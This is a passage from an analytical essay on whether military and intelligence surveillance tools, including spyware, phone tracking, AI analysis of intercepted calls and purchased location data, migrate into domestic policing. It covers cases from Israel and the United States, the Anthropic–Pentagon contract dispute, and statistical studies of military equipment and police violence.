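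The health ministry gave the Shin Bet an infected person's phone number. The service worked out which phones had been nearby over the previous two weeks, and the ministry texted their owners an order to quarantine. Police could enforce these orders. For a few weeks they also used phone locations to check whether people were staying at home, until a parliamentary committee refused to let that continue.

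The High Court limited the tracing in two rulings. In April 2020 it held that the government needed a law, not just a cabinet decision, to keep using the Shin Bet this way. Parliament passed one in July. In March 2021 the court ruled that, from the middle of that month, the service could trace only the contacts of patients who did not cooperate with the health ministry's investigators. The government revived wider tracking when the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, but stopped within days.

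The tracking was also less precise than interviews. Israel's State Comptroller reported in October 2020 that 3.5% of the people the Shin Bet located were infected, compared with 24% of those found by human investigators. Phone records can't show whether two people were in the same room or separated by a wall.

This example only partly fits the legal precedent route. The database already held Israelis' records, so no data was brought back from an occupied territory. The programme changed the purpose for which the state could search those records. The court could narrow that purpose because the government had announced the programme, whereas nobody could have brought a court case about the Tool's first 18 years.

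### What is known about ICE and Paragon

ICE contracted with Paragon for an unspecified product. Paragon's best-known product, Graphite, can read messages in encrypted apps. A 2023 executive order bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | ICE signs a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary |
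| October 2024 | The Biden administration halts work to check it against the executive order |
| August 2025 | ICE reactivates the contract under the Trump administration |
| 20 January 2026 | ICE closes the contract |
| 1 April 2026 | Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, tells lawmakers that he approved the use of a spyware tool |
| May 2026 | DHS says ICE has no relationship with Paragon or the company that bought it |
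| 23 July 2026 | Senator Gary Peters complains that ICE has not answered questions about Graphite |

The contract had clearly ended by late 2026, but ICE may still have been using spyware. DHS would not say whether the agency could still reach Paragon's tools through another company, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). YAC News writes that Lyons approved a tool from the product line Italian intelligence had used, which would mean Graphite. That goes beyond the evidence, because his letter did not name the tool. It is also unclear whether agents have used it inside the United States.

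Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, wanted to know how many times ICE had used Graphite, on whom and under what law. His staff had first asked for a briefing in December 2025. In his letter, published by the committee (HSGAC, 2026), he argued that ICE would have to follow the federal wiretap law, whose conditions are stricter than those for an ordinary search warrant. DHS says its methods comply with the Fourth Amendment.

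A lawsuit has produced little more information. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE found 673 pages that might answer a request for records about the contract, but had released only 77 by June 2026, most of them heavily redacted. In one document, Paragon described the mission its product would support as enforcing "the nation's immigration and customs laws". This is broader than Lyons's stated purpose of fighting fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, but a supplier's sales document is weak evidence of what ICE intended. In the same papers, Paragon promised to help customers in "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution". Police need some secrecy while watching a suspect, but a defendant must be able to find out later how they got their evidence.

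Paragon presents itself as more ethical than its rivals and says it sells only to democracies that pass its checks. In early 2025, WhatsApp found that about 90 of its users in several countries had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. Researchers confirmed that the targets included journalists and activists in Italy. Paragon says it ended its Italian contracts after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether they had spied on a journalist. Ending the contracts was a real sanction, but Paragon did so only after WhatsApp had discovered the attacks.

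### Kidnappings, terrorism and ordinary crime

Police have good reasons to want both kinds of tool. If a child's kidnapper leaves his phone on, a cell-site simulator can narrow a rough location to a single house in time to save the child. An investigation into a planned bombing may depend on messages that spyware can read but no phone company can decrypt. Mexican officials used Pegasus to hunt for the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, according to the New York Times. Officials describe successes like these, but no government has published how often spyware worked, or how often an older method would have worked as well.

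Police have used these tools for much more than emergencies. In 2015 USA Today identified more than 800 Baltimore cases in which police had used a cell-site simulator, many of them involving ordinary street crimes such as phone thefts. Police in Annapolis, Maryland, got permission to use one to look for a robber who had taken $56.77 worth of chicken wings and sandwiches from a delivery driver. Mexican agencies have also been linked to the use of Pegasus spyware on journalists and lawyers.

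Kidnapping is therefore a good reason to let police own a simulator, but not to let them hide it. Emergency powers already allow officers to act first and go to a judge afterwards, and a kidnapper gains little from reading in a court file that police can locate phones, since most people know this. The case for secrecy is stronger with spyware, because a company that learns the details of the flaw it exploits can fix it. Police could still tell a judge and the defence that they had used spyware, and what it collected, without revealing how it got into the phone.

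### Sorting a seized phone with AI

Police can also unlock phones they have seized. Cellebrite, another Israeli company, leads this market. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) found from procurement data that, as of September 2026, ICE had set aside $96 million over five years for Cellebrite's systems, compared with $35.5 million in the previous deal. Cellebrite's largely civilian history makes it a better example of parallel development than NSO. It began by making devices that phone shops used to copy customers' contacts from an old handset to a new one.

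A phone can hold more material than a detective has time to read. AI software can now group photographs by what they show, translate messages and pick out conversations that seem to be about drugs or money. In early 2025 Cellebrite began offering generative AI that summarises chats.

Suppose a phone holds 50,000 messages, of which 20 matter to the case. If the software finds 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the detective has to read 19 useful messages and about 500 useless ones, roughly a hundredth of the total. But the detective won't see the one relevant message the software missed, which might be the suspect's alibi. The defence will know to look for it only if the police disclose that software sorted the messages and hand over the full contents of the phone.

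AI also makes it easier for police to search a phone for things unrelated to the reason they seized it. A detective with a warrant to look for drug deals might not have had time to read a suspect's messages about politics, but software can sort those as quickly as the rest. As with Pegasus in Israel, the court would have to specify what the software may look for, and somebody would have to check that the search stayed within those limits.

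ICE wants to connect data extracted from phones to its other data. ICE documents describe feeding the extracts into an analysis platform that the agency has not yet bought, according to YAC News. In November 2026 Homeland Security Investigations also asked companies about supplying up to 1,500 intelligence analysts, some of whom would build AI agents that carry out chains of searches with little human prompting. ICE calls the request market research, and companies have until 7 January 2027 to reply.

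## AI analysis of intercepted and purchased data

Software that sorts the messages on one seized phone can also sort a whole population's calls. The best-documented attempt is by the Israeli army's Unit 8200, which stored Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers. American law lets domestic agencies obtain large amounts of personal data without a warrant in two ways. The FBI can search messages that intelligence agencies intercepted while targeting foreigners, and immigration agencies, like the military, can buy phone location records. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, went to court after the US Defense Department punished it for refusing to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans.

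### What language models change

Intelligence agencies have long been able to record more than their staff could listen to. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write, translate and summarise, and they take over much of the listening and reading.

Speech recognition software turns a call into text, and a model translates it, so an officer who knows no Arabic can read what a Palestinian said. Analysts can then search the text by meaning, because the software converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A keyword search for "knife" returns irrelevant results such as recipes and misses a man who says he will take something sharp from the kitchen, but a search by meaning may find him. A model can also condense everything one person has sent in a year into a page about their friends, debts and politics.

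Leaked documents give a sense of the scale. By July 2025, Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The documents don't show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Suppose, though, that an agency wanted to go through 200 million hours of calls once:

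| | Analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or volume | One hour of work per hour of audio; 1,800 working hours a year | 9,000 words per hour of audio; two tokens (the word fragments that models process) per word |
| Assumed price | $50,000 per analyst per year | 10 cents to transcribe an hour; 50 cents to read a million tokens |
| Work required | 111,000 analyst-years | 1.8 trillion words to transcribe and read |
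| Total cost | $5.6 billion | $22 million |

On these assumptions, the software costs about 250 times less than human workers. The prices are guesses, but even if the software cost ten times more, it would still be about 25 times cheaper. The larger obstacle to using human workers is finding 111,000 people who understand the dialect.

Someone still has to check the results. If the average call lasts three minutes, 200 million hours is 4 billion calls. If one in a million is about a planned attack, and the software finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it would flag 3,600 relevant calls and about 4 million irrelevant ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. At five minutes per flag, 185 analysts could check them all in a year. An army could assign that many analysts, but the work would be tedious, and a commander in a hurry might skip it.

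### Unit 8200's store of calls

The store grew out of a wave of stabbings in 2015, many of them by Palestinian teenagers whom the security services had never heard of. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, wanted a way to predict such attacks. One of his subordinates described the solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that year. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with a separate area on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, it could keep the calls of millions of people. Its goal was "a million calls an hour". Microsoft says the meeting was about cybersecurity and that Nadella attended for only ten minutes.

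Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used the store to plan air strikes in Gaza and that it often led to arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and didn't have a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the store. Keeping everyone's calls makes an excuse easier to find, because most people have at some point said something that sounds bad out of context.

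All of these sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a count of attacks prevented. Unit 8200 failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. Critics quoted in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) blame this partly on the unit's belief that speech-to-text programs could replace fluent Arabic speakers. The failure is an imperfect test of the store, because the army became more eager to keep Gaza's calls there after the attack.

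### A model trained on private conversations

Unit 8200 also set out to build its own large language model. Existing models could process the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects people speak on the phone. Few transcripts of such speech exist online, but the unit had millions of recorded conversations. A source described calls with no intelligence value, such as one person telling another to come outside, as "gold" for training, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

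Three security sources confirmed the project, and an officer who introduced himself as its leader had described it at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024. The best-known figure, 100 billion words of training text, comes from a single source. Spoken at normal speed, that much text would last about 11 million hours, although only part of it came from surveillance. In March 2025 it was still unclear whether the army had deployed the model.

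Smaller language models were already being used to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and identify people who expressed anger at the occupation. One source said the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Commanders no longer had to wait for Unit 8200's linguists and could choose suspects themselves from growing lists. A source said that sometimes a commander simply wanted "100 arrests per month in his area".

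The sources worried more about how many arrests the models made possible than about the models' accuracy. The army can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month terms, often on a vague suspicion. Better software would not have protected people in Xinjiang either, because arrest quotas had a similar effect there. The army responded only that professionals supervise its tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

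The store and the models show what an agency can do once it holds a population's messages and few laws restrain it. No police force is known to have bought or copied them, so they are not examples of migration to domestic policing.

### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September 2025 that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company relied on its own business records and did not look at the ministry's files, because it promises customers privacy. Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting based on information Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

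The cut-off came too late to deprive Unit 8200 of its data. The unit seems to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article in August, and sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Berger notes that military officials told Israeli reporters they had backed everything up and the army's capabilities were undamaged. The officials had a motive to say so, but the month and a half between the article and the cut-off was plenty of time to make copies.

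In 2026 the consequences mainly affected Microsoft's own staff and procedures. Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli office, left after an internal investigation, and the company put the office under its French branch, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. In June Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which reported no change in the outside lawyers' findings. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer attention to employees' security clearances abroad and an anonymous channel for staff concerns.

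Microsoft still sells the ministry AI services, including translation. Translation helps make stored intercepted calls useful to commanders who don't know Arabic. The company doesn't say what the ministry translates, and if it never looks at customers' content, it may not know.

The calls also led to a legal complaint in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the data protection regulator to act, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the data had facilitated war crimes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

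### The FBI's searches of intercepted messages

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets American agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from companies such as Google. The act's special court approves the general rules once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

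If a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Chicago, the agency gets the cousin's messages too. The FBI receives part of the collection and can search it for the cousin's name without a warrant. It would need one to get the same messages from the cousin's email provider. The official leaflet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the FBI's yearly totals of searches for Americans:

| Year | Searches | Change from the year before |
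|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The intelligence director's office called the last change a slight increase, but it is slight only compared with the earlier totals. The long fall followed tighter rules. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law and, with some exceptions, banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. Those searches were the use closest to ordinary policing.

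The totals also depend on what the FBI counts as a search. In 2024 Justice Department overseers learned that agents had been using a filter to pull up a particular person's messages with a target, and that the FBI had not been recording this as a search. AI could make the totals still less informative, because an agent who read a model's summary of all of a target's correspondence could learn about a cousin in Chicago without typing the cousin's name. It isn't publicly known whether the FBI uses language models this way.

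Judges have repeatedly found abuses. In an opinion released in 2023, the surveillance court described improper FBI searches for people arrested in the protests after George Floyd's murder, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court still approved the programme because it thought the FBI's new rules would help.

Another case concerned Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. In 2019 an appeals court held that searching the stored messages could count as a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, even if the government had collected them lawfully. A trial judge then ruled, in a decision made public in January 2025, that the FBI should have had a warrant. The reasoning was close to that in the Baltimore case, where judges objected to police looking through the stored images. But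 the judge let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand because she found that agents had acted in good faith.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after months of short extensions, because Congress could not agree on a renewal. Guariglia (2026) had argued in *The 702 Ultimatum*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law should lapse unless Congress required warrants. A similar warrant proposal had failed in the House on a tied vote in 2024. Collection continued after the law expired because the court had approved a year of it in March, and that approval outlasts the law. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the approval runs until 17 March 2027. This helps explain why lawmakers were in no hurry to renew the law a month after it expired, as Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported.

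In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, warning of danger to Americans at home and to troops abroad. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That is a good argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on searching them for information about Americans. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

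Section 702 shows how foreign surveillance can reach domestic policing through legal precedent. The statute authorizes spying on foreigners, but it also allows a domestic police agency to access Americans' messages. Its scope may be moving closer to police work, since ExecutiveGov reported that the court approved a new certification for counternarcotics in 2025.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

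Many phone apps send the user's location to advertising companies, along with an identifying number for the phone. Brokers collect and sell these records. The records usually have no names, but a buyer can draw a shape around a building on a map, list the phones that were there and see where each one spends the night. Looking up that address in a property register often gives the person's name.

Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter*, the ruling on phone companies' location records, doesn't apply to commercially available data, because the government doesn't force anyone to provide it. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden. The agency said that its supplier's data included phones in the United States and that staff had received permission to search the American records five times in two and a half years. The agency itself had set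 the rule requiring permission.

Other parts of the military bought such data for operations abroad. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to Locate X, a phone-tracking tool. Motherboard also found that a broker whose customers included military contractors got some of its data from a Muslim prayer app with tens of millions of downloads.

Immigration agencies were buying phone location data by 2018. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that they had used the data to find people crossing the border and to identify immigrants they later arrested. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had all used purchased location data without completing the privacy assessments required by law. One employee had used the data to track co-workers. ICE told the inspector general it had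 stopped using such data, but in 2025 it bought new tools from the company Penlink, one of which draws on the locations of hundreds of millions of phones, according to 404 Media.

The border agency had also bought Locate X, so soldiers and immigration officers used the same product. But the data came from the advertising industry, and both kinds of agency took it up at about the same time. Because their use developed in parallel, the shared product is not the strong evidence for the vendor route that it would normally be.

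In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass a bill that would require agencies to get a court order for data they now buy, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups again asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

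Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were running on classified networks through a partnership with Palantir. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

Pentagon officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and they had no interest in it, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. The second point is serious because voters can remove a president but not a technology company's chief executive, and an army needs to know that its software won't stop working because the supplier disapproves of a mission.

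Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law had not kept up. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. According to an internal memo by Amodei that leaked in March, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. The memo gives only one side's account, but if it is accurate, the dispute was over an actual use of AI, not just a principle.

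Anthropic refused to give way by the 27 February deadline. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept similar limits. The wording it first published relied largely on existing laws, and critics objected that those laws permit the analysis of purchased data. Within days OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal information the government has bought. The amendment also excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless the two sides agree otherwise. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems,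 with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved.

As written, the amended terms cover much of what Anthropic had wanted, but the ban begins by referring to applicable law and covers only deliberate surveillance. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an analyst who comes across Americans while searching a foreign data set hasn't violated the ban.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The results so far conflict:

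- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order permanently blocks the measures before her, including the instruction to other agencies to cut ties. The Pentagon may still stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
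- In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic was considering its options.

The Pentagon can therefore keep the label under the second statute and exclude Claude from its own purchases, while Lin's ruling limits how far it can punish the company elsewhere. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) treats the August decision as a matter of protected speech. The decision gives companies some protection when they criticise the government's plans for AI, but it doesn't make those plans illegal.

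### What a contract clause can prevent

A contract clause can keep one company's product out of a surveillance programme, provided the company can tell how the customer is using it. Microsoft could not tell how its product was being used until journalists informed it. OpenAI's plan to keep its own safeguards running would help with obvious misuse, such as a request to rank every protester in a city, but it would help less if an analyst asked for summaries of a thousand files one at a time and combined them elsewhere.

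The customer can also go to another supplier. The Pentagon had one within hours, and Unit 8200 reportedly turned to Amazon. OpenAI had refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model, but +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army later used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft. An agency can also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no supplier can cut it off. Transcribing and sorting calls wouldn't require the best model available.

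Delay still has some value. Moving to a new supplier takes time and money, and a public refusal lets voters and legislators know what an agency wants to do. But Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them, which would remove even this check.

The clauses also protect only some people. Anthropic supports the use of its models for lawful foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's ban on surveillance covers Americans. An American unit that stored and summarised the calls of an occupied population would not break either company's rule on domestic surveillance. In the United States, a person whose movements an agency analyses is not a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it. The bill the House passed in 2024 would have applied to every supplier and kept illegally bought data out of court.

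## Objections to the boomerang thesis and the statistical tests

Some critics of the boomerang thesis argue that governments have always policed part of their own population harshly, so it makes little sense to ask when such methods arrived from abroad. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this view, because it was about surveillance of Americans and the method did not have to be tried on an occupied population first.

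### Racial policing before overseas empire

Schrader, the historian of Cold War police advisers, thinks these policing practices began in the United States, which had slave patrols and frontier wars long before it had colonies in Asia. When its advisers later trained foreign police, they taught what they already knew. In *The Imperial History of US Policing*, he told the scholar Dan Berger that those practices came from "slavery, settler genocide of native peoples, labor repression, and Jim Crow".

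Other scholars have looked for a better image than the boomerang. Nisa, Agee and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-8*, a discussion of Schrader's book, suggest a double helix, in which controlling crime at home and fighting insurgents abroad belong to one project. Morefield (2020), in *Beyond boomerang*, calls the relationship "fugal", after music in which several voices take up the same theme. According to a review of Schrader's book in Small Wars Journal, police abroad adapted American techniques to local conditions, and Americans then brought the altered versions back.

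American police already used tear gas before US police advisers promoted it abroad. In the 1960s, police in the United States began to replace the older type, CN, with CS, a more painful chemical that US forces were using in Vietnam. The war may have contributed to the switch.

The same problem arises with SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams, which the Los Angeles police pioneered in the late 1960s. Coyne and Hall present them as a boomerang. John Nelson, an officer who had served in a Marine reconnaissance unit in Vietnam, proposed small, heavily armed squads modelled on that unit, and Daryl Gates, later the police chief, got the department to adopt them. Nelson is good evidence for the personnel route. Coyne and Hall also cite Gates's service on a destroyer in the Second World War, but that is hard to connect with house raids. Schrader agrees that SWAT brought ideas from counterinsurgency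 into the department, but says its racism and militarism had long been central to policing in Los Angeles. SWAT was new as a programme that other departments could copy.

The historian Christopher Agee doubts Schrader's argument that "broken-windows" policing, which cracks down on minor disorder, descended from counterinsurgency, because it took nearly thirty years to catch on and became widespread only in the 1990s. Agee attributes the delay to cuts in city police budgets, since this kind of policing needed a lot of officers. Philadelphia had 20% fewer officers in 1994 than in 1979. He also argues that federal money can't have driven the change, since it never exceeded 1.1% of Philadelphia's police budget between 1980 and 1995. Schrader concedes that the sums were small, but replies that federal agencies mattered because they spread expertise and stimulated local demand. He adds that the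 agency that funded police at home copied the structure of the one that advised police abroad.

Schrader's objection defeats any claim that harsh policing began in the colonies. It is weaker against documented cases of a method moving from overseas to domestic use, because a method can start at home, change abroad and return. But researchers then have to identify what changed abroad.

Go's work also suggests a reply, which is that long-standing racism at home can't by itself explain why police adopted particular methods at particular times. According to Higate, Go's account begins in London in 1829, when the authorities saw Irish immigrants as a threat, and follows how the British gradually stopped thinking of crime as Irish. The perceived threat varied, so it can help to explain changes in policing. But it could also have led police to invent new methods at home, so Go also needs the veterans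 to show that the methods came from abroad.

### Was there ever a peaceful police force?

Sabrina Axster and Ida Danewid object to the whole idea of a return in *Countermapping the Carceral Security State: Beyond the Imperial Boomerang* (2025). They argue that saying war has "come home" implies that police were once civilian and peaceful, which they never were for enslaved people, Indigenous nations and striking workers. They made much of this case earlier, with four other scholars, in *Colonial Lives of the Carceral Archipelago* (2021), which quotes the political scientist Alison Howell's claim that "war has always been at home in America".

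Methods also moved between colonies without returning to the imperial capital. Canada's North-West Mounted Police, founded in 1873, included many veterans of the Royal Irish Constabulary. The boomerang metaphor describes this movement badly because it implies that methods return to where they started. Axster and colleagues would rather study what the police forces had in common, which they think was their role in protecting property and disciplining labour under a racially unequal form of capitalism.

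Their history of London's police, however, fits the boomerang thesis rather well. Robert Peel worked out his ideas about policing while helping to govern Ireland, then founded the Metropolitan Police in 1829 as Home Secretary. By the standards used for Edward Henry and fingerprinting, Peel is a promising example of the personnel route. A document in which he connected a specific London practice with Ireland would strengthen the case.

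The claim that war and policing were never separate is also difficult to test, because a contract showing that an army's tool reached the police would support it, and so would a police tool with no military past. The migration thesis is easier to test, since a search of the records can fail to support it. But a list of transfers can leave out why the police wanted the tools, which the critics' attention to property and labour can help explain.

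Grabert, Kotzur and Salehi's *Imperial Boomerangs* keeps the image of the boomerang but divides it into three: a boomerang of governing, one of "imperial subjectivities" and a material one. The division helps because each needs different evidence. An inventory can show that equipment came home, but not that an officer came to see a neighbourhood as occupied territory.

### What the Second World War did to the police

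If soldiers automatically brought the methods of war home, American policing should have changed most after 1945. In *Cops at War* (2021), Schrader estimates that 10% to 20% of police joined the armed forces during the Second World War. By the 1950s at least a fifth of police, and possibly a third, were veterans of the war or the occupations that followed.

Yet he concludes that the war made police forces more professional and more alike, rather than militarised in today's sense of taking on military weapons, vehicles, surveillance technology and tactics. They adopted stricter discipline and more military-style training, and worked more closely with the FBI and with each other.

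Some of these changes came from a shortage of police. The number of uniformed officers in New York fell from 17,926 to 15,579 in three years. Kansas City had difficulty hiring police, so it replaced foot patrols with motorised ones, which needed fewer officers, and kept the motorised patrols after the war. A historian who knew only that the city's patrols became more mobile during the war might attribute the change to the Army.

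War also expanded surveillance inside the United States directly. The FBI held conferences to teach local police how to pass on complaints and intelligence, and more than 7,000 police executives attended in 1940, before the country was at war. According to the FBI's director, local police helped the bureau arrest 1,212 Japanese, 478 German and 81 Italian citizens in the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

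This is strong evidence against a simple version of the thesis, in which more veterans mean more militarised police. Coyne and Hall could answer that most of these men had fought enemy armies and had little practice in controlling civilians. Schrader thinks that later militarisation built on wartime foundations. He also notes that Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which he calls colonial, set trends that mainland police later followed. That pattern is closer to what the boomerang thesis predicts.

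### The tools that stayed abroad

The evidence for the boomerang thesis consists mostly of military tools that reached domestic policing. Historians rarely write about methods that an army tried in one place and abandoned. Suppose armies develop 100 tools of control over some period and police later adopt 12 of them. A historian could write a book about those 12. But if police also adopt 48 of 400 comparable civilian tools, the adoption rate is 12% for both, and use in war makes no difference to whether police adopt a tool.

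Coyne and Hall accept part of this, conceding that some interventions may have little or no effect at home. They also claim only that the changes are hard to reverse, not permanent. Their best defence is their prediction that the less visible methods are the ones that return, because it can be tested. A researcher could list every method an army used in one occupation, have people who don't know what happened next rate how visible each one was, and check which ones reached the police.

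South Vietnam's compulsory identity cards show why such a list would have to be compiled carefully. The United States never adopted them, which loosely fits the prediction. But an identity card is also a surveillance tool, and a researcher who already knew it had not been adopted might be tempted to classify it as visible.

Selection bias is a serious problem for the general thesis, but not for a single well-documented case. Henry's fingerprint index came to London from Bengal, regardless of how many other colonial methods never did.

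### Surplus military equipment and crime

Statistics can avoid the selection problem by comparing places that received military equipment with places that did not. Simple totals are not enough because they don't account for population growth. In the roundtable, the geographer Megan Ybarra notes that killings by American police rose from 245 a year to 359 between 1950 and 1973, although police had adopted "nonlethal" weapons. But the population grew from about 152 million to 212 million, so the rate rose only from 1.6 to 1.7 per million people.

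Most of the research concerns the 1033 programme, named after a section of a 1996 defence law. It lets police acquire surplus military equipment for roughly the cost of shipping. The equipment includes rifles, armoured vehicles and night-vision devices, but much of it is ordinary items such as clothing and office furniture.

Researchers can't just compare crime in counties with and without the equipment, because police may ask for it when crime is rising. The economists Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova tried to solve this problem in *Police Officer on the Frontline or a Soldier?* (2017). When the military spends more, it later has more equipment to give away, and counties that often receive aid get the most of it. They therefore tested whether crime in those counties changed differently from crime elsewhere as national military spending rose and fell. For 2006 to 2012, they estimated that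 10% more aid led to 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 people. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 3,500 serious crimes per 100,000 that the FBI counted in 2009.

The method works only if nothing else affected frequent recipients differently at the same times. That is a demanding assumption, since the period includes a deep recession. In the same journal issue, Matthew Harris and colleagues used other sources of variation, including how far police were from the depots that hand out equipment. They found fewer assaults on officers and fewer complaints from the public. Attorney General Jeff Sessions cited findings like these in August 2017, when the Trump administration lifted President Barack Obama's limits on the programme.

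Two papers in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021 undermined these results. Anna Gunderson and colleagues found serious irregularities in the county-level data behind the earlier work. Using newer records for individual police agencies, they found no credible evidence that the equipment reduced crime. Kenneth Lowande used 3.8 million archived inventory records to show that earlier researchers had not observed the sources of most of the variation in what police held. For example, if a sheriff received a vehicle in 2007 and returned it in 2011, a later inventory could suggest that he had never had one.

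Lowande also ran a better test, using Obama's order that several hundred departments give up certain items. Lowande compared these departments with others that kept similar equipment, before and after the recall, and found little or no effect on violent crime or officers' safety. But the recall covered a narrow range of items. By 2016 police had returned 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. Bayonets probably prevented little crime in the first place, so the result is weaker evidence about rifles or night-vision devices.

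The evidence that equipment makes police more violent has similar weaknesses. In *Militarization and Police Violence* (2017), Casey Delehanty and colleagues studied counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire. Their model predicted 0.287 police killings a year in a county that received no equipment and 0.656 in one that received the maximum, an increase of 129%. But the four states have only about 50 counties, killings are rare, and few counties come near the maximum. The study also relied on the programme's transfer records, so the gaps that Lowande found may affect it too. People who reject the early findings on crime because of the data should be equally careful with this result.

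Jonathan Mummolo (2018) studied SWAT teams, which are more a practice than a piece of equipment. He detected no reduction in crime or improvement in officers' safety when American police agencies acquired one. After accounting for crime rates, he also found that Maryland police sent the teams more often to areas with more Black residents. This is consistent with Go's argument about racial threat, but it doesn't show where the police got their tactics.

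### Do veterans use more force?

About 19% of American police officers were veterans, compared with 6% of the population, according to *When Warriors Put On the Badge* (2017), an investigation by the Marshall Project. In Boston, from 2010 to 2015, officers who had served in the military received more than 28 complaints of excessive force per 100 officers, while those who had not received fewer than 17. A complaint doesn't prove that an officer did anything wrong, and the comparison doesn't account for where the officers worked.

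Jennifer Reingle Gonzalez and colleagues published a more careful comparison of Dallas police officers in the *Journal of Public Health*. Veterans who had been deployed had nearly three times the odds of being involved in a shooting as officers who had never served, and veterans who had not been deployed had about twice the odds. If 2% of officers without military service were involved in a shooting over some period, three times the odds would mean about 6% of deployed veterans were.

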